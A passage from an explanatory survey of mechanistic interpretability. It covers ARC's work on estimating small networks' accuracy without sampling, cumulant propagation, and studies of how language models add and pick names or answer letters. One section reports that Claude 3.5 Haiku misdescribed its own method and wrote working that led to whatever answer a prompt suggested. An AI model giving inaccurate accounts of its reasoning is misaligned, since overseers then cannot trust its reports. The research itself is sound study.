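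The network can only make mistakes in the two wedges where both units end up active. These contain the line a = b, where the right answer changes. The network's answer changes where k₁a = k₂b instead. Training made k₁ and k₂ equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, which tilts the network's boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong on the two thin slivers between the boundary and the line, one on each side of the origin. All directions from the origin are equally likely, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full turn:

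(2/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured error rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

It also does well on surprise accounting. Rescaling the units and working out the wedges add no surprise, because neither step depends on a favourable result. The rest of the surprise comes from the following checks.

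| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Whether a or b has the larger coefficient in each wedge with one active unit | 4 |
| The near-equality of k₁ and k₂ in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The estimate is almost exact, so almost no surprise about the accuracy remains. The Alignment Research Center considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimisation in training, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The four comparisons in the third row follow from the size checks in the second, so 36 bits might be enough, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

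### Thirty-two parameters

The researchers essentially used brute force on the ten-parameter network, checking every region. This stops working for longer sequences because each new number can divide every existing region again. In the ten-parameter network, the first number creates two regions, depending on its sign, and the second divides each into three. If every later number did the same, a sequence of ten would have 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. A network with 16 units can divide the regions much more finely.

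The number of checks grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the network's parameters contain only a limited amount of information. The 432 parameters take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so training cannot have put in more bits of optimisation than that. Checking 39,366 regions at one bit each would already exceed this limit, and would take too much computation to compete with sampling.

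Symmetry can reduce the number of checks. In the hand-built network for two numbers, changing the signs of both inputs swaps P and Q, which swaps the logits, so it is enough to check the regions where a is positive. Trained networks have such symmetries only approximately, so treating two regions as symmetric saves work but introduces a small error.

The researchers used approximate symmetries in this way to make two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy. The estimates rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation, but both were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they more or less fully understand this network, though they are less sure of this than they are for the ten-parameter one. They also used what they had learned to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

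### 432 parameters

The network for sequences of ten numbers has far too many regions to check, even with symmetries. The researchers looked instead for units whose activations have a simple meaning. They found five of them, which hardly depend on the other eleven. If N₂ is the value of unit 2 before the network reads the number x and N₂′ is its value afterwards, the weights of these five units are close to

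N₂′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄)

N₄′ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄)

N₇′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x)

N₆′ = ReLU(N₂ − x)

N₁′ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x)

The values of units 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. Suppose N₂ + N₄ equals this running maximum, m, which starts at 0. After the network reads the next number, x, unit 2 holds m and unit 4 holds ReLU(x − m), which is the amount by which x exceeds m, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is max(x, m), the new running maximum. This is the formula of the top-up network, applied once for each number.

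Unit 7 then holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 uses only unit 2, which lags one number behind, so it holds the maximum of all the numbers except the second-to-last, minus the latest number. The contributions of the other four units to unit 1 combine to leave out the third-to-last number. The researchers call these quantities leave-one-out maxima.

The table shows the five units for the sequence 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 if the weights were exactly as above.

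| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the latest number, 3, to the values in the last row gives 5 for unit 7, 4 for unit 6 and 5 for unit 1. Leaving out the 2 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out the 5 lowers it to 4, which is the second-largest number. So leave-one-out maxima can show both where the largest number is and what the second-largest is. The running maximum starts at 0, so these maxima can be misleading when fewer than two numbers are positive, which happens in about 1% of random sequences of ten.

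The researchers extended this idea to a hand-built network with 22 hidden units, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. The trained network has only 16 units, so it can't work in exactly the same way. Apart from the five units above, the researchers found no match between its units and those of the hand-built network. Most of the other eleven connect strongly to many units, which makes them hard to separate.

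Even the formulas for the five units are approximate. The researchers did not keep track of the errors, which matter more for the more complicated units. They therefore could not turn their partial explanation into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. They expect that such an estimate would require combining this kind of analysis with the symmetry-based method for the smaller networks, mostly with an algorithm instead of by hand.

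The Alignment Research Center has issued a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A good method should also work for networks with the same layout from other training runs. The researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to do this for most of the larger networks in AlgZoo.

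### Readers' attempts

Several readers took up the challenge in 2026. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input these units receive from the previous hidden state depends mainly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. Each number is multiplied by a coefficient that varies with how long ago the largest number appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% for some groups of inputs. The reader could only partly derive the formula from the weights, and did not establish what ten of the other units do or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

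Another reader simplified the inputs by setting every number except the two largest to zero. The network then always gave the right answer. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced its accuracy, so there was no small circuit to isolate.

According to this reader, the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network processes the sequence, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A shift about a quarter as large distinguishes a sequence in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from one in which those two numbers are swapped.

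Someone asked in reply whether the reader could turn this into a mechanistic estimate. The reader then worked out which units are active at each step for each pair of positions the two numbers can occupy. Once the active units are fixed, all the steps after the second of the two numbers reduce to a single matrix. This makes the network much easier to analyse, but only when the other eight numbers are zero.

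The network makes no mistakes on these simplified sequences, so an accuracy estimate based on them would be 100%. On ordinary sequences it is wrong 4.7% of the time, and those mistakes must depend on the eight numbers that the simplification removed. The description explains why the network is usually right, but estimating its accuracy mechanistically also requires working out how often the smaller numbers change which units are active and cause a wrong answer.

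The formula for units 1, 6, 7 and 8 also falls short because the reader fitted it to recorded activations. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, says that a mechanistic method must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This applies to the parts of a network as well as to the whole. For example, if two units are correlated on 100 samples, the method must not assume that they are correlated in general. It has to deduce this from the weights.

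Nobody appears to have met the challenge as of early December 2026. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, published in mid-2026, still says that designing good methods for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models".

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center wants to beat sampling so that it can estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Such events may be too rare to turn up in any feasible number of tests. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an event that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The event's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, with about three million samples in total.

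The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling. In its basic form, it states that every network design has an estimator that takes a network's weights, a short explanation of the network's structure, and a tolerance ε. The estimator may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

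This is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The explanation may be about as long as the list of the network's parameters, and it doesn't have to make sense to a person.

The conjecture as stated has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the right average. The full version closes this loophole by giving the network an additional input, called the context, and requiring the estimator to do well on average over random contexts, since a short explanation cannot list the answer for every context.

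The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term with no formal definition. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then finds an output of 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it would still use an average of 0 for the inputs it hasn't checked. To give an estimate of 1, it would need an explanation of why the output is always 1.

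The intuition behind the principle is that an average far from its expected value must have a cause. For example, a network with 100 binary inputs might have an average output of 0.49, although a simple argument predicts 0.5. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and the network happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given an explanation that identifies those ten inputs, the estimator can find the average by checking the 1,024 combinations.

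The principle is bold. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would imply that one can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. The evidence for the principle is mainly that it seems to hold in particular cases and that nobody has found a convincing counterexample. The 432-parameter network is not a counterexample, because it may have a suitable explanation that nobody has found. A stronger form of the principle states that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, in about the time that training takes.

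A different attempt to strengthen the principle has failed. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) had hoped to avoid the undefined word "mechanistic" by proving that some estimator is always strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N for N samples, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … does. The researchers conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which requires only a slight advantage over sampling. If they had proved this, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this purely formal property.

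They found such estimators for several problems, but in December 2026 they reported a counterexample to the general claim. An internal OpenAI model had found it, and they verified it in Lean, a program for checking proofs. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that limits how often an estimator may look up values, and it makes the main version very likely false. It doesn't apply to the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a method match sampling. Hilton and colleagues regard it as a small setback for the principle and a larger one for the hope of replacing the principle with a simple formal test.

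### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Wu and colleagues estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them on any inputs. The average is over inputs from a standard normal distribution, as in AlgZoo.

The average output of a single ReLU unit can be found with a standard calculation. If a unit adds 3 times one input to 4 times another, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. When t is normally distributed with mean 0, the average of ReLU(t) is the standard deviation of t divided by √(2π), so this unit's average output is 5/2.507, or about 1.99.

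The next layer is harder because its inputs have been through a ReLU, so they no longer follow a normal distribution, and they also depend on one another. Wu and colleagues describe their joint distribution with cumulants, which are the means, the variances and covariances, and higher-order terms that are zero for a normal distribution. Their method, cumulant propagation, starts with the cumulants of the network's inputs and computes those of each layer in turn. The cumulants of the weighted sums are easy to compute exactly. For each ReLU, the method uses a series of polynomials and drops the terms that should be small.

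In a wide network with random weights, most of these terms are small. The covariance between two different units is typically around 1/√n, where n is the number of units per layer. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K and ignores the rest, its squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ. Each additional order divides the squared error by about n but takes about n times as much computation. Sampling also needs about n times as much computation to divide its squared error by n, so the basic method only matches it. Storing the cumulants of order three and above more compactly makes the method about n times faster, so it beats sampling in wide networks. The proofs assume polynomials in place of the ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU networks.

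Wu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer and compared the results with averages over about 17 billion samples.

| Hidden layers | Efficiency compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better, and over 100 times in some cases |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The method does worse in deeper networks because errors build up from layer to layer, but it is especially good at estimating rare events. Wu and colleagues used it on networks with four hidden layers to estimate how often a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would usually miss, the typical error was below 30%.

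### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation relies on high-order cumulants being small, and training undermines that assumption. These cumulants have no reason to be large when the weights are random, but training selects weights that make units work together, so they may become large. In the worst case, the method could drop the most important terms.

Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but somewhat less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less accurate as the network's weights became less random.

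In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the project to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are part of the base case, and following how training changes them is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues propose separating a trained network's weights into a random part, which cumulants can describe, and a structured part that training added. A method would probably need a record of the training to identify the structured part.

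By late 2025, the Alignment Research Center had made some progress on a simple kind of trained network, which has one very wide hidden layer and is trained by changing only the weights after that layer. The researchers believed they could collect the information they needed during training, but they did not yet have an efficient way to calculate the answer from it.

The 432-parameter network is hard to understand for other reasons besides its training. It has only 16 units, so errors that shrink with width may still be large. It also uses the same weights at every step, which can create patterns that hardly ever occur when each layer has its own random weights. The Alignment Research Center therefore expects even recurrent networks with random weights to be much harder to understand than MLPs.

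### A contest on random networks

Because cumulant propagation is weak in deep networks, the Alignment Research Center set up a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with AIcrowd, a platform that hosts programming competitions. Entrants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of each unit within a fixed computation limit. The rules allowed sampling, but the Center strongly expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

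The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units. Many leading entries appear to have combined variants of cumulant propagation with small trained networks that used the cumulants to improve their predictions. For Phase 1, the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers. The best methods then tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

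Two entrants' reports illustrate the problem. *Phase 1 write-up* describes a stabilised form of cumulant propagation that scored 1.77 × 10⁻⁶, where lower is better. The same team's sampling entry scored 3.07 × 10⁻⁷, almost six times better. In *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator*, an entrant began with a simpler method that treats activations as normally distributed. Multiplying its estimates by one fixed number cut the squared error to about a third, but adding third-order cumulants didn't reduce the error in the last layer any further. The information that could have corrected the remaining error shrank by a factor of about 2.7 every five layers and was undetectable by the 32nd.

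Published reports like these may not be representative. *A technique census of Phase 1* mentions an entrant who looked through 1,405 scored submissions and found 864 that did better than their own, almost none of which had a public explanation.

For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. AIcrowd closed submissions on 17 October 2026. One entrant expected the winners to be announced on 15 November, but there was no sign of published results by early December, so it is unclear whether a mechanistic method won on the wider networks.

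## How language models add

Language models can add small numbers, though nobody designed them to. Researchers can therefore check whether their findings about small networks also hold for networks with billions of parameters. A language model receives text in units called tokens, and in Meta's Llama 3 models every whole number up to 999 is a single token. Like the networks for modular addition, these models receive 36 and 59 as symbols, with no direct information about their digits or size.

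Three teams have published detailed explanations of how language models add such numbers. At first sight they describe three different methods.

### Tracing the answer to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, diagrams of how information flows from a prompt to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

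1. Train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, or features, are usually easier to interpret than the model's own. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
2. Run the model on a prompt and fix the attention weights at the values they take there. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, add an error term to make up the difference.
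3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. With attention fixed, the input to a feature is a sum in which each earlier feature contributes its activation times a weight.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.
5. Suppress each group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The last step is necessary because the second network may produce the same MLP outputs in a different way.

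To find out what the features do when the model adds, the researchers plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, they found one path for the approximate size of the answer, another for its last digit, and a third of intermediate precision.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the two numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
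| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither path is enough by itself, but 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within five of 92.

The features in the first row work like entries in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Suppose a feature adds a number g(a) that depends on a to a number h(b) that depends on b, and is active when the total is positive. Then

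[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot detect only sums of 5. The model needs an intermediate step to detect a particular sum.

Suppressing parts of the graph mostly had the expected effects. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the path for the last digit shut down, the estimate near 92 remained, and the model answered 98. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for the 9 led to 91, while 6 + 6 would suggest a last digit of 2.

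The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### The limits of attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

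One reason is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and don't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but didn't show how the model had recognised that option as the right one. The graphs also don't explain where their error terms come from. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, nearly everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was error. Finally, the graphs leave out inactive features, even if the answer depends on those features having been switched off.

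The second network is only an approximate guide to the first. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers, much as errors compound in compact proofs.

Addition is unusually easy to study because researchers can plot a feature's activity on every problem. When they labelled features from ordinary text alone, they made many mistakes. For example, they labelled the feature for 6 + 9 as one for sums ending in 5. For most of what a language model does, there is no complete set of inputs on which to check for such mistakes.

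### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to give 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it had got the answer. The model described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, including those for the approximate sum.

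"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards right answers. Neither process requires the model's explanation to match how it adds. A model's description of its method is another output, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right.

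The graph is incomplete, so it is stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that the model doesn't carry. The reply was also partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. This is a single example from a model released in 2024, so it doesn't show how often such descriptions are wrong. But Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when a prompt suggested an answer to a harder calculation. The model wrote out working that ended at whichever answer they suggested.

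### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) directly examined the MLP neurons of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, instead of training a second network. They focused on the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

Researchers began by copying activations from one problem into another, one part of the model at a time, to see which parts changed the answer. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough to achieve nearly all of the model's performance.

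Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one is active on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or when the two numbers are the same. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

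A language model can add by combining several rules that each only narrow down the answer. Suppose that one neuron raises the logits of results from 90 to 99, another those of multiples of 5, and a third those of odd numbers. Each neuron raises the logits of many wrong answers, but 95 is the only number whose logit all three raise.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. It counted a neuron as a match if the overlap between the problems that activated it most and those the rule predicts met a threshold of 0.6. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Removing the neurons that the rules predicted would matter for a particular problem did far more harm than removing the same number of others.

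These experiments show that the neurons matter where the rules imply they should. But the researchers removed neurons without putting idealised rules in their place, so the experiments don't show that the rules alone would produce the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of matching rules doesn't explain its mistakes. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less.

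Language models seem to use the same neurons for arithmetic when a problem is written in different formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama 3 models and found a set of neurons shared across bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97% of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. The copied activations may already contain the answer, so these corrections are weaker evidence for a shared method than they seem.

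### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts with how models represent numbers. It studies three models on the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B solved 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 98.0%.

As in the networks for modular addition, the activations vary in waves, here repeating mainly every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Part of the activations also grows steadily with the number. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore describe each number as a point on a generalised helix with four circles and one line. This takes nine values: a cosine and a sine for each circle, and the number itself.

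They propose that the models then add the angles, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, this gives the following angles, leaving out whole turns:

| Numbers per turn | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

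The circle of 100 already determines the last two digits, and the others help to separate neighbouring numbers, as the extra circles do in modular addition. The numbers 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the information that separates them has to come from the line or from something outside the helix.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two numbers' helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

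Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helical representation by changing the first number in a problem and then trying to restore the original answer. Copying in the original number's full activations raised that answer's logit by 8.34. Copying in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary with nine values and 3.09 for a polynomial. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

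The evidence for the Clock is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, the same gap that Nanda and colleagues left in their account of modular addition. Finding a point for the sum afterwards doesn't identify the Clock, because the Pizza algorithm produces one too. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock might be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama than in the other two models.

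### Whether the accounts conflict

Differences between models cannot explain the disagreement, because Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. The two accounts are largely different descriptions of the same neurons.

Suppose a neuron's input follows the wave cos(36° × (s − 5)), where s is the sum, which repeats every ten numbers. If the neuron is active only when the wave is above 0.9, it responds only to sums ending in 5, because the wave reaches at most 0.81 at other sums. Another neuron might follow cos(3.6° × (s − 95)) and be active above 0.95. It would respond to sums from 90 to 100 and from 190 to 200. Nikankin and colleagues would classify the first neuron as following a remainder rule and the second as following a range rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe both as reading from the helix.

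Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to add. All are in layer 18, where they make up 0.2% of the MLP. They fall into groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Each neuron in a group pushes the activations in some direction on the circle for that period, and together the pushes point to the sum's position on the circle. Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%.

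Llama might combine the two numbers by multiplying values that depend on them. Its MLPs multiply pairs of values, which the ReLU layers in the small networks could not do directly. When the model worked with months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiplied a value that depended on one input by a value that depended on the other. For ordinary addition, both values depended on both numbers, so it is less clear how the model combines the numbers.

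The work on months also shows the danger of generalising from small networks. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve, which might lead one to expect modular addition on that circle. Feucht and colleagues established this by copying activations from the question about August into an addition problem, which led the model to answer 14. Sometimes it answered 114, which is at the same point as 14 on all the circles.

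The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is broadly compatible with the other two. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same rules as Nikankin and colleagues, but also traced how some feed into others, so they call the result a "graph of heuristics". They say their paths for approximate size and last digit resemble the slow and fast waves in the helix. But some of their features respond to numbers that begin with a certain digit, a pattern that waves don't describe well.

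Whether this counts as an algorithm depends partly on how much detail one includes, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models have no single coherent algorithm, because many separate rules contribute to each answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark see an algorithm because the rules together implement a rotation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes another way to organise the rules, in which each neuron belongs to a circuit for one digit of the answer. A neuron for results from 200 to 290, for example, would help determine the first digit.

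### Other models and longer numbers

Models differ in some respects. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for the directions in a model's activations that determine its answer to an arithmetic problem. The directions that best matched waves accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from Google.

The difference may have to do with how the models split numbers into tokens. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama can write a number up to 999 as a single token. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), how numbers are split into tokens determines whether models trained only on addition develop waves at all. Even though Gemma writes one digit at a time, Juan and colleagues found that it holds more of the answer than the next digit. They took pairs of results with the same first digit,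 such as 52 and 57, and swapped a part of the activations that hardly affects the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to match the other number in 77.6% of cases.

Writing one digit at a time makes carrying harder, because the model has to write the first digit before the ones that determine the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down.

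In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the quantity is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer is 6. If the quantity is close to a whole number, such as 0.99, a small error in the model's estimate can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one. The model did make such mistakes, mostly in these borderline cases. Probes and maps of the activations also showed that the quantity changed smoothly along them, but this doesn't show that the model uses the quantity.

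A network can also learn to carry explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained to multiply, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network stores the carry for the next digit at the position of the space. The paper suggests that large language models rely on heuristics instead because their training data never required systematic carrying.

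## The cost of explaining one behaviour in a larger model

Two older studies tried to explain behaviours for which, unlike addition, researchers cannot test every input. The model in one study was about 600 times the size of the model in the other.

### Choosing the right name in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters. It used the task mentioned earlier, in which John gives a drink to someone and the model has to name Mary. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

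They worked backwards from the answer. They replaced what one attention head sent to the logits with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for the right name fell. Once they had the heads that mattered most, they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back to the input. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. The main groups carry out three steps:

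1. Detect that "John" has occurred before, and record where.
2. Steer attention away from "John".
3. Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

When Wang and colleagues fixed the attention heads outside the circuit at their average values, the circuit kept 87% of the average gap between the two names' logits.

Removing heads showed that the mechanism was more complicated than these steps suggest. Three heads normally copy the name, but deleting all three reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Two more heads make the right answer less likely, possibly to keep the model from being too confident.

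A circuit can score 87% and still omit a route that the model uses. To check for this, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they could test only a few. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads had similar effects on both. But a search for the worst cases found subsets whose removal made the two differ by 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original gap of 3.56. The researchers also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model can't do the task without them.

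If the model follows these three steps, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary's day, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Errors rose as predicted, but the algorithm doesn't explain why the model was still right in the other 77% of cases.

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) ran the circuit by itself on similar sentences. The table gives the average gap between the logits of the right and wrong names.

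| Mentions of the right name | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the altered sentences, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which fixed everything outside the circuit at its average. The heads that detect repetition then received real information only about the second "John", so the circuit always suppressed "John". In the intact model, one of the suppressing heads divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

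The list of parts held up better than the algorithm. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same heads, with some additional connections from the input.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 5,120 attention heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) asked how Chinchilla gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is right. They couldn't study this in a smaller version, because the one with 7 billion parameters gave the right letter only 26% of the time, about as often as guessing among four options would. Chinchilla gave the right letter 68% of the time.

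Researchers found 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, that together accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Copying the activations of all 45 from a question with a different right answer was mostly enough to make the model give that answer's letter. The most informative heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output.

These components are only the end of the circuit. They depend on earlier parts of the circuit to determine which answer is right, and Lieberum and colleagues could offer only a tentative sketch of those parts.

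They also tried to find out what information the letter-copying heads use to pick a letter. They could compress this information to three dimensions without making the heads perform worse, and guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. The heads apparently use both a letter's place in the list and its identity.

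The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 87% for GPT-2 Small is how much of the behaviour remained when only the circuit was left. The 80% for Chinchilla is a share of the last contributions to the answer. Wang and colleagues traced the attention heads all the way back to the input, while Lieberum and colleagues mainly explained the final step.

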